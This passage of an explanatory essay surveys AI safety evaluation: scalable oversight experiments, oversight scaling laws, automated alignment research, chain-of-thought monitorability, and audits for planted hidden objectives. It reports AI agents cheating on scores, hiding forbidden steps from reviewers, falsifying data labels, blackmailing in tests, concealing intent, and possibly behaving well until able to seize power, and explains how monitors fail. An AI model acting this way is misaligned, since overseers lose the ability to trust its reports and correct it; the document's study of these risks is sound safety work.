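Training worked better with material that looked nothing like the test. In these examples, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on them matched the best test score with about a twenty-eighth of the material, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The same pattern appeared in models that Anthropic sold. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

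The test was useful because blackmail seemed to be a symptom of something broader. Training on similar cases removed the symptom, so a good score then meant very little. Anthropic had lost a way to detect the underlying problem and had not fixed it. A passed test is therefore stronger evidence if the people who train the model have never seen the test's scenarios. Even then, a developer that makes 20 versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best is fitting the model to the test, though more slowly than by training on similar cases.

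These experiments used mid-sized and small models from one company, so the exact figures may not carry over to other developers. With the better method, Opus 4.5 scored 0 per cent on the blackmail test, but the write-up of the experiments says that the developer's audits still cannot rule out situations in which it would choose to take catastrophic action.

### The situation that nobody can rehearse

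Even a test that no model could recognise and no developer had trained on would have to be one that people could survive if the model failed. Yudkowsky and Soares build their main argument on this in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book. They divide the development of AI at the point where a system, or a group of systems, becomes able to kill everyone if it prefers to. Before that point, developers can watch a system fail, learn from it and try again. Alignment has to hold after that point, when a failure would leave nobody to try again. But developers can safely test only a system that has no real option of taking over, and the system may well know this, so its behaviour in the test doesn't settle what it would do if it had that option.

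In one illustration, somebody wants to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of a country and, to be careful, first makes him mock dictator of a town. If Bob behaves well there, it may be because the townspeople are watching and could beat him up. The temptation to misuse pretend powers also differs from a real dictator's temptation to order the army to "oversee" an election.

Developers could convince a system, falsely, that it has a chance to seize power, and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on systems that people are able to fool. A weaker system that has only been told it has a weapon is in a different situation from a more capable one that builds a weapon or an escape route for itself and understands it in detail. Developers could instead try to read a system's internal state and predict what it would do with real power, but the prediction would rest on a theory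 of how minds change as they grow more capable, and nobody could have tested that theory on a system that had such power.

An AI could pass a safety test without deceiving anyone and still behave badly later. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, distinguishes this worry from deception with two examples. The cyclist Lance Armstrong looked clean because he was good at hiding his drug use. King Lear had to decide how much power to give each of his daughters, having seen how they behaved only while he still held it. An AI like Lear's daughters could behave well, with nothing to hide, while people are in charge, and change when they no longer are. A perfect lie detector would expose an AI that was hiding something, as Armstrong was, but it wouldn't detect this problem.

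Carlsmith agrees that this is the central difficulty and calls it "generalization without room for mistakes". A dangerous input, in his terms, is a situation in which the system could really succeed at going rogue, and a safe input is one in which it could not. Developers have to train and test on safe inputs and get good behaviour on dangerous ones. He breaks the job into four steps:

- The system follows instructions on safe inputs.
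- It isn't faking this in order to mislead the people who study it.
- It goes on following instructions when the inputs become dangerous.
- The instructions themselves rule out rogue behaviour.

Carlsmith expects the fourth step to be comparatively easy, since most reasonable instructions plainly forbid actions such as sabotage and escape. The third step is the leap that Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can test. Carlsmith thinks people sometimes make such leaps with good reason. For example, he is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. Engineers also landed people on the Moon at the first attempt. And a system only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one.

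Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes, but say those engineers had strong theories of what they were building. No such theory exists for AI, and even good theories can fail in new conditions. Newton's laws predicted nearly everything astronomers could see, and a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was one of the few signs of a problem. A regulator who had refused an interstellar mission because of that discrepancy would have been right, even though the decision would have looked absurd. The comparison with trusting a friend is also weaker than it looks, because people know a great deal about how other people behave but have no similar experience of superhuman systems.

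AI developers can run an enormous number of experiments on their systems. Carlsmith imagines a button that shows how a system behaves in every situation that is safe to test, which developers could press after each change to its training. No psychologist could study a person that thoroughly. But as systems improve, fewer situations are safe to test. An examiner can safely talk to a weak model about anything, but a superintelligence that was very good at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at all.

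The main practical reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that developers can extend a system's powers gradually and learn at each stage. A company might first let an agent propose changes to its software, then make them with a person's approval, then make them without approval, and only later run a data centre. At each stage, the developer can predict what the agent will do with its new freedom and compare the prediction with what happens. Carlsmith adds that if the first step that could be dangerous goes well, this is meaningful evidence about the method, and the system that proved safe can help with the next step. Developers can also study similar transitions where failure is harmless.

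This reply seems strong against failures of the King Lear kind, provided that they begin small. The events of 2026 offer some support, since agents misused modest freedoms long before they could overpower anyone, and people noticed. Those events also suggest that good behaviour is still fragile. Mythos 5 condemned an attack when answering a question, then carried it out when the only change was that it was working on a task. The change from limited permissions to real power over people would be far larger. Even with small steps, there is still a first step at which a failure would be irreversible, although that step can be made smaller.

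The reply is much weaker against a system that deliberately behaves well at every stage until it expects to win, because each success would wrongly make its developers more confident. This is why Carlsmith's scheme requires developers to rule out faking before relying on anything they learn from safe inputs. He thinks there are several ways to try to rule it out, but that they could easily fail.

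## Checking work that people cannot judge unaided

A test needs a marker who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. But if a superhuman system writes a million lines of complicated code, or designs an alignment method for its successor, perhaps nobody can tell whether the work is sound. Poor marking also does damage during training, because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever the marker approves of, including convincing mistakes.

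Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge work they could not judge alone, often with AI assistance. Researchers test these methods on easier cases, where somebody knows the answer but keeps it from the judges. They can't score the methods on a system that outperforms everybody, because nobody has the answers they would need.

### Non-experts in charge of a model that knows more

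In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used a 2021 proposal by Cotra as the basis for an experimental design called sandwiching, so named because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. For example, people without medical training might try to get a model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or a textbook. Once the non-experts are satisfied, doctors mark the result. If the doctors find errors, the researchers change the method and start again. They are looking for a method that non-experts could rely on at the first attempt, without doctors to correct them.

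In the simpler first experiment, participants could only chat with the model, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions in specialist subjects. Another answered questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the story.

| | Specialist exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
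| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The people who had the model's help scored higher than the model alone and higher than they had scored unaided. They did this by cross-examining the model. Some asked about each answer option in a separate conversation and looked for contradictions. Others asked for a quotation and then searched the story for it.

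The sample was tiny, with four people per task after Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each group for doing too well alone. The more serious problem is overconfidence. Of the 84 pooled exam answers that participants gave with the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, only 81 per cent were right, so about 16 were wrong when there should have been about one. Participants had sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they couldn't check it. They also saw the correct answer after every question, which the overseers of a superhuman system would not.

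### Letting two models argue

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models of equal ability argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Each model looks for the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone, as a person chatting with one model does. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose, so that telling the truth is the best way to win.

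Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried this with the same collection of stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Only the debaters could read the story, but a tool showed the judge which of their quotations were genuine. For comparison, the researchers ran "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single model that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

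| | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive models led the AI judges to more correct answers in debates but fewer in consultancy. This matters because training a model on people's approval tends to make it persuasive. Most people who use AI decide every day whether to accept one model's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this puts them in the position of the judge in a consultancy.

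Khan's judges were at a disadvantage only because they hadn't read the story, but a superhuman system would also reason better than its judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using AI judges that were mostly weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But where judge and debaters had the same information, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. On the reading tasks, a weak judge that could read the text did better than one that judged a debate about it.

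Kenton and colleagues also tested models that chose which answer to argue for. A consultant that picked the wrong answer convinced the judge as often as one that picked the right answer, so training on those verdicts would reinforce the consultant's errors. In debate, judges were much better at catching wrong choices, though they also rejected some correct ones.

Kenton and colleagues used no human judges, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that this mattered. It reports five experiments with 507 people, on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, which still left 42 per cent of their verdicts wrong. Accuracy on related subtopics rose from 51 to 58 per cent, but with a *p*-value of 1.0, so this is not evidence of an effect. Weaker AI judges made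 no comparable gain in most settings and got worse in some. A company that replaces its human judges with weaker models may therefore lose the benefit of debate.

The other gap is that the 2024 experiments merely told finished models to argue, while the theory behind debate predicts honest arguments only from models trained against the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to the real use. A judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and its verdict serves as a training score. The paper finds that the critic helps the judge. It also cites an earlier result that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. A safety case built on debate would have to show that models get better at criticising answers as fast as the answers get harder to criticise.

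### A weak teacher and a strong student

A different approach accepts that the marking will be poor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked in OpenAI's Superalignment programme and asked whether a strong model could learn what a weak teacher meant in spite of the teacher's mistakes. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They trained a large model on those labels. Finally, they trained an identical large model on the correct answers, to find the ceiling. Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

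$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60 per cent of the questions right, the student it trains gets 75 per cent, and the ceiling is 85 per cent. The student gained 15 of a possible 25 points, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that copied all its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, would have a PGR of 0.

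Students nearly always did better than their teachers. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 taught GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model already knows how to do the task from pretraining, so the teacher only has to indicate which task it is. But if the student trains for too long, it begins to copy the teacher's errors. When the student was rewarded for keeping its own confident answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, it recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap.

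The method did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task closest to real alignment training. It recovered about 10 per cent there. The researchers also tried a chain in which a small model taught a medium one, which taught a larger one, and so on. The chain helped on chess puzzles, made little difference on language tasks and made none on the preference task.

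"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" acknowledges that a superhuman system might be harder to teach than GPT-4 was. Having read so much human writing, it will probably have an excellent model of human judgement, so it could copy people's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. GPT-4 had also seen plenty of human-level answers during pretraining, which made its ability easier to draw out, but no such examples would exist for superhuman work. Nor could anyone calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR), because it depends on the ceiling, which is the strong model's score when trained on correct answers.

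Later results are better, at least where researchers can score them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a very small model, with half a billion parameters, to label preferences for models 14 and 28 times its size. On questions about academia, baking, engineering and philosophy, the larger models scored an average of 53.9 when trained with human labels, 55.8 with the small model's labels, and 56.6 when training also used the small model's confidence. Training on a weak model's labels may therefore work better than training on the noisy human labels it learned from. But the differences are small, and the scores came from another AI model that predicts what people like.

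### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

These experiments each describe a few pairs of models. To set a standard, a regulator would also want to know how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system pulls ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made a first attempt to measure this with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer has a rating of *G* and the system trying to evade it has a rating of *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is:

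$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

With a gap of 400 points in skill at the game itself, the exponent is 1 and the weaker side's chance of winning is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. But a model with high general ability may be only mediocre at deception. Engels and colleagues therefore gave each model two ratings in every game, one as overseer and one as evader, and compared both with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models. They expected skill to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model has mastered the game, just as two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw.

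They tested four games:

| Game | The overseer's task | Which side gained more from general ability | Oversight succeeds at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the secret killer among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Evader | 10.0% |
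| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate may be the worst of the four games, even though it looks like the best, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. In the other three games, a player who acts at random almost never wins.

The success rates in the table already assume the best possible chain of overseers. In a chain, people trust a weak model to check a slightly stronger one. If the stronger one passes, it checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Whether a chain helps depends on how much the game favours the overseer when both sides are equally capable. The following examples use the paper's equations for a simple case in which each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role.

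| General gap | Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Best chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | None | 9% | 9% (a single step; two steps would give 6%) |
| 400 | 400 | 50% | 58% (two steps) |
| 1,200 | 800 | 9% | 83% (seven steps) |

If the overseer has no advantage, cutting a 400-point gap in half gives it a 24 per cent chance at each step, and both steps must succeed. If it has a large advantage, each short step is nearly safe, and a chain of overseers can cross a gap that would defeat a single one. Developers who want to rely on chains should therefore look for ways of checking that favour the checker, and should not expect extra links to make up for the lack of that advantage.

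The figures are rough. The weakest and strongest models were only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena, so the results for a gap of 400 extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The hidden flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people, and smarter models didn't hide them any better, though their flaws worked more often. The calculation also treats the links as independent, but in a real chain, a flawed model that passes one check then does the next check.

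### How good is good enough

Kenton and colleagues would have been impressed if judges aided by debate had clearly outperformed judges with no help and, ideally, matched judges with all the information. In their experiments, judges aided by debate did not match fully informed judges, and they clearly outperformed unaided judges only where the judges lacked information.

Average accuracy also makes a judge look safer than it is. If a judge is right 88 per cent of the time, rewarding a model for whatever the judge approves pushes the model towards the 12 per cent of cases the judge gets wrong. An overseer who knows which verdicts are doubtful can withhold them, so well-founded confidence may matter more than a few points of accuracy. Bowman's participants lacked it, since their most confident exam answers were wrong about 19 times as often as their confidence implied.

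Having to repeat the check for each new generation of AI makes the requirement stricter. Engels and colleagues suggest calculating a half-life of control, the time it takes for the chance of having kept control to fall to one half. If each generation's check succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the half-life is 69 generations. At 90 per cent, it is between six and seven. With one generation a year, and if every failure meant extinction, Russell's looser limit would require each check to succeed 99.999999 per cent of the time. None of the experiments comes close to measuring such a high rate, let alone achieving it.

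For some work, the gap in ability hardly matters. The programs that checked the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 are far less capable than the model that helped to find it, but they reject a false step however clever its author is. In the terms of Engels and colleagues, the overseer has mastered the game. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* ranks other kinds of work by how hard they are to judge. Tasks with a single number to improve are the easiest. Experimental science is harder, though people have a good record of judging it. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, which is a comparatively weak check.

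### When AI does the alignment research

Alignment research includes all three kinds of work, and companies want to automate it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has prioritized this automation over making its models better at research mathematics. He also observes that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure, which is a problem if the hardest parts of alignment are also the least measurable.

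Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI examine this problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They focus on the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next system is to be secretly working against its developers. Making that estimate involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, an AI might draw the wrong conclusion from a sound experiment, and its reviewers might make the same mistake.

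Combining the results can also introduce errors. Suppose ten AI-written studies each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a hidden flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 10 billion if their errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if they share one blind spot. The reader of the assessment may be unable to tell which figure applies.

Training the AI on human approval doesn't solve this, because people can approve work that is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two other approaches. Developers can train the AI on tasks they can check and hope that good performance carries over to tasks they can't, as in weak-to-strong generalisation. Or they can improve how the work is graded, for instance by splitting a fuzzy task into parts that people can judge. Neither approach has yet worked reliably enough on the tasks that people can't judge unaided.

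Experiments on automated alignment research have so far used only problems whose solutions can be scored. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings, and a remote server returned the performance gap recovered (PGR) for each attempt. Two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after a week of adjusting existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

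The significance of that 0.97 depends on how well the methods work on other tasks and models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, found on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The team suspects its trial was too simple, but also concludes that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

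The agents also cheated in ways that the researchers hadn't predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. Others changed their guess on a single test question and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the entries. They could do so because they still understood the agents' methods, but they expect the methods to become harder to understand. Anthropic uses "alien science" to describe a future in which AI systems get results that people can't verify.

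Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put much more effort into the judging. Teams of five agents tried to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small models, among them deception and flattery. The agents worked to improve their scores on three to five public tests for each failure, and the researchers then checked the results in several other ways:

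- They kept one more test hidden from the agents.
- They ran the automated audit Petri, which puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.
- They applied the winning methods to models up to 4.7 times as large.
- They made each agent describe its method in a short paper before it saw any result, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test, and most of the improvements also appeared in the audits. Agents that worked towards only one public test did not find methods that carried over. These results are more convincing than a single high score, and they partly address the worry about training on the test.

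The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. That comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. More troubling, 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs involved cheating, and that figure includes only cheating that was detected. In some of those runs, the agent hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer, which was the same model as the agents.

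Both experiments show that AI can do useful alignment research once people have decided what to measure. Chen and colleagues chose problems with existing tests for this reason, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Neither experiment asked the agents to decide whether good scores on ten known failures make the next model safe, which is the kind of fuzzy judgement that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

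Some tasks cannot be scored because testing the result would be too dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for AISI's alignment team, calls these tasks "unsafe to verify". If an AI claims to have found a faster training method, people can check the claim by training a model, but they cannot safely test a method meant to keep a superintelligence from seizing power. Research on making AI more capable may therefore be easier to automate than research on making it safe, and could pull further ahead as both speed up.

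### Stand-ins with no reason to mislead

A sceptic could dismiss most of these experiments because the models had nothing to gain by deceiving anyone. GPT-4 had no reason to mislead the small model that taught it. Kenton's debaters had been trained to be honest, which may have handicapped the side that had to lie. Engels and colleagues instructed their evaders to deceive. A superhuman system with its own aims could answer honestly until it reached a question that mattered, and examiners who couldn't read its reasoning might not notice the change. Two debaters might also cooperate to mislead the judge.

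Debate partly answers this objection because a model assigned the wrong answer has to make the best possible case for it. Even a normally helpful model therefore gives the judge practice against skilled deception. Bowman and colleagues count this as a reason to use debate in sandwiching experiments. The practice is limited, though, because each debater still argues to win, and collusion between debaters would remove the conflict the method depends on.

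Models can also mislead people without any larger plan. The agents that hid forbidden steps from their reviewer were only trying to get a higher score. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research agents could even produce a compelling but catastrophically wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive anyone. If so, the experiments with cooperative models already test for a serious risk. A method that fails to catch honest mistakes is unlikely to catch deliberate ones, so failure in these experiments is strong evidence against a method, but one that succeeds still needs to be tested on deliberate mistakes.

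That harder test would use models trained to deceive across many tasks by people who know exactly what the models are hiding. Engels and colleagues considered this more realistic than instructing models to deceive, but they couldn't do it for all their models because many were proprietary and only the companies that own them can retrain them.

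## Reading a model's reasoning and internal state

Suppose a company asks a model to look for weaknesses in its own safety training, and the model reports that it found none. It may have searched properly and failed, or it may have found a weakness and not reported it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives deliberate underperformance in safety research as an example of something a monitor can't identify from a model's actions alone, because the poor result looks the same whether or not it was deliberate. Examiners therefore look for evidence inside the system, by reading the reasoning that the model writes out or studying the activity of its network. They can also test their own skill by searching for a flaw that someone has planted in a model.

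### Why written reasoning can be informative

A transformer, the network design behind nearly all frontier models, produces text one token at a time. For each token, information passes up through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning can follow one another. The model can return a result from the top layers to the bottom only by writing it down and reading it again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) concludes that on sufficiently hard tasks a model must use its chain of thought as working memory, much as a person needs paper to multiply two long numbers. Because the model learned from human writing, it tends to use words there in their ordinary sense. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to, and they could stop doing so.

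Developers also have to keep the reasoning out of the training that shapes the answers. In a typical reinforcement learning run, the scorer grades only the result. A coding agent that cheats on its tests gets the same reward whether or not it first writes "Let's hack", so it has no direct incentive to leave the phrase out, and models do write such things. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when developers penalised "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. According to Pachocki, OpenAI has tried to avoid training on the reasoning since releasing its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and hid that model's reasoning from users mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it.

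Training still puts some pressure on a model's written reasoning even when no one grades its content. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may change the reasoning too, and a limit on length rewards the model for skipping steps. Even if a model needs written reasoning as working memory, it may not write down the incriminating part. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety.

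### Measuring how much a monitor can learn

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor, usually another AI model, can predict facts about a model's behaviour from what it is allowed to see. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of three types:

- Intervention: researchers ask a question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the model's answer, the monitor should be able to find its influence in the reasoning.
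- Process: experts list the few valid ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to work out which one the model used.
- Outcome property: a grader can reliably tell whether the model did something, such as cheating on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict this from the reasoning.

OpenAI summarises the results with a score called g-mean², which combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches (the true positive rate, TPR) with the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone (the true negative rate, TNR). *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) defines the g-mean for outcome properties as the geometric mean of these two rates, so its square is their product:

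$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. (The intervention evaluations need an extra correction, because a model's answer can also change by chance.)

The 2025 results were mostly encouraging. Most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and in almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Two large reinforcement learning runs reduced monitorability little, but the effect of a much larger run is still unknown. The main exception was a test of flattery, where monitorability was very low.

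OpenAI trained a family of models that differed a hundredfold in pretraining computing power. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. It also cost more to run, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Developers can therefore choose to pay more for a model that is easier to monitor, at least for now.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a method that takes fewer resources. Any capable language model rates the reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer). Developers could run this on almost any transcript. But reasoning can be clear and complete without being the reason the model gave its answer, and the hint experiments test for that problem.

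### Why OpenAI can rely on it less and less

Nine months after those results, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen substantially. Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths, and so was the full record of its reasoning and actions. Most of the gap arose because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when Astra reasoned at greater length.

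Pachocki attributes the decline to three causes. One is that a modern agent's reasoning is now mixed with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which makes the boundary between what they train on and what they leave alone less clear.

Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. OpenAI had earlier welcomed the opposite result in a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Evaluators test this ability by asking a model to follow a rule while it reasons, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the rule 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent. OpenAI doesn't yet know why the rate has risen, though it is fairly confident that it didn't significantly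 train on the reasoning directly. Following a rule about letters is different from concealing a plan. *The First Few Tokens Matter* also found that, across 12 models, the relation between this kind of control and monitorability depended on the choice of rule and evaluation. The figures are therefore better read as a warning than as a measure of how much oversight has been lost.

The remaining cause Pachocki gives is that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. Tests by AISI suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. This cause is probably the hardest of the three to reverse. A company can change which exchanges it supervises, but as long as it keeps improving pretraining, fewer dangerous tasks will require the model to write anything down.

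A change in design could have the same effect. According to Fortune (2026), The Information reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that leaves part of the reasoning outside natural language. OpenAI disputes the reporting. It told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that nobody intended this (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that a model's written reasoning can leave out key factors behind an answer, even when the model couldn't have reached the answer without writing the reasoning out. Astra's answers to one set of health questions show how this might look. A patient's stated opinion shifted the answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, and this mismatch remained when the reasoning was longer.

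The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to be monitorable worked in several settings, including on models whose monitorability had already degraded. It leaves open whether the gains last through further training. That matters because rewarding a model for informative reasoning still puts pressure on that reasoning, and the earlier attempt to penalise bad thoughts backfired.

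### Looking at the network itself

Interpretability is the study of a network's internal workings. When a model processes a sentence, each unit in the network produces a number, called an activation. In one simple method, researchers collect activations while a model is being honest and while it is lying, then train a small program, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart. If the probe also works on new examples, a monitor can run it while the model is in use. This could reveal something that the model never writes down, and Astra's shorter reasoning makes such evidence more valuable.

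Researchers can score a probe like any other monitor, by how many lies it catches and how many honest statements it flags. OpenAI points out that its monitorability evaluations could compare interpretability methods with chain-of-thought monitors on the same tasks. Suitable examples for training and testing a probe are hard to get, however. Researchers can tell a model to lie about the capital of France and be sure that it did, but nobody has labelled activations from a superhuman system that was secretly planning to take power. A probe trained on instructed lies may have learned to recognise something about being told to lie, and would then miss a lie that the model told without being instructed to.

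In 2025, Korbak and colleagues saw promising progress in interpretability but wrote that it would need further breakthroughs to become a reliable, practical tool for overseeing agents. OpenAI's position in September 2026 suggests that chain-of-thought monitoring still had no ready replacement. Its system card lists activation monitoring among the alternatives under investigation, and Pachocki hopes to train monitors at scale with direct access to the network.

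For now, methods that read a model's internal state may be more realistic as a cross-check on its written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues suggest testing whether these methods also flag the words that a chain-of-thought monitor treats as important. If a model writes that it rejected a drug because of its side effects, but changing the activations linked to side effects leaves its answer the same, the written explanation is suspect. Agreement between the two methods would be better evidence than either alone, as long as they don't fail in the same cases.

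### Searching for a planted flaw

An examiner who finds nothing wrong with a model needs to know how often the same search would find a flaw that was there. Investigators can test this by auditing a model that someone else has deliberately trained to have a flaw, without being told what the flaw is. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the flaw was a hidden objective to exploit known errors in the system that scored the model's answers. Three of four teams found the objective, using interpretability, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team, which could converse with the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find it.

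Three of the four teams succeeded, which is a good result from a very small sample. If each team had independently searched for a different flaw, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 19 to 99 per cent. All four teams searched the same model for the same flaw, so the experiment shows even less about finding flaws in general.

A clean audit also proves less than it seems to. Suppose examiners think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and their audit finds such objectives 75 per cent of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to:

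$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.25}{0.20 \times 0.25 + 0.80} \approx 6\%$$

If real flaws are better hidden than planted ones, and the audit finds only half as many, the chance falls only to about 14 per cent. Either figure is a useful reduction, but both are far higher than the limits Russell proposes for the risk of extinction.

Automated audits, like the Petri conversations that Chen and colleagues used to check their agents' work, make it easy to repeat the search many thousands of times, which can uncover rare behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put Astra through a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs.

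Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. It had only three days, and Astra often wrote that it thought it was being evaluated. Apollo knew this because it could read Astra's reasoning for two of those days. Auditors of a less monitorable model would lose that clue, so the decline in monitorability weakens audits too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditing techniques have to go beyond the chain of thought.

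### Monitorability as a pass mark

Altman and Brockman want to tie their first capability limit to monitorability, and OpenAI has made a similar promise about its own models. It "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but it hasn't published the limit. To turn this into a pass mark, somebody has to choose which behaviours a monitor must catch, what share of them it must catch, and how many false alarms developers can tolerate.

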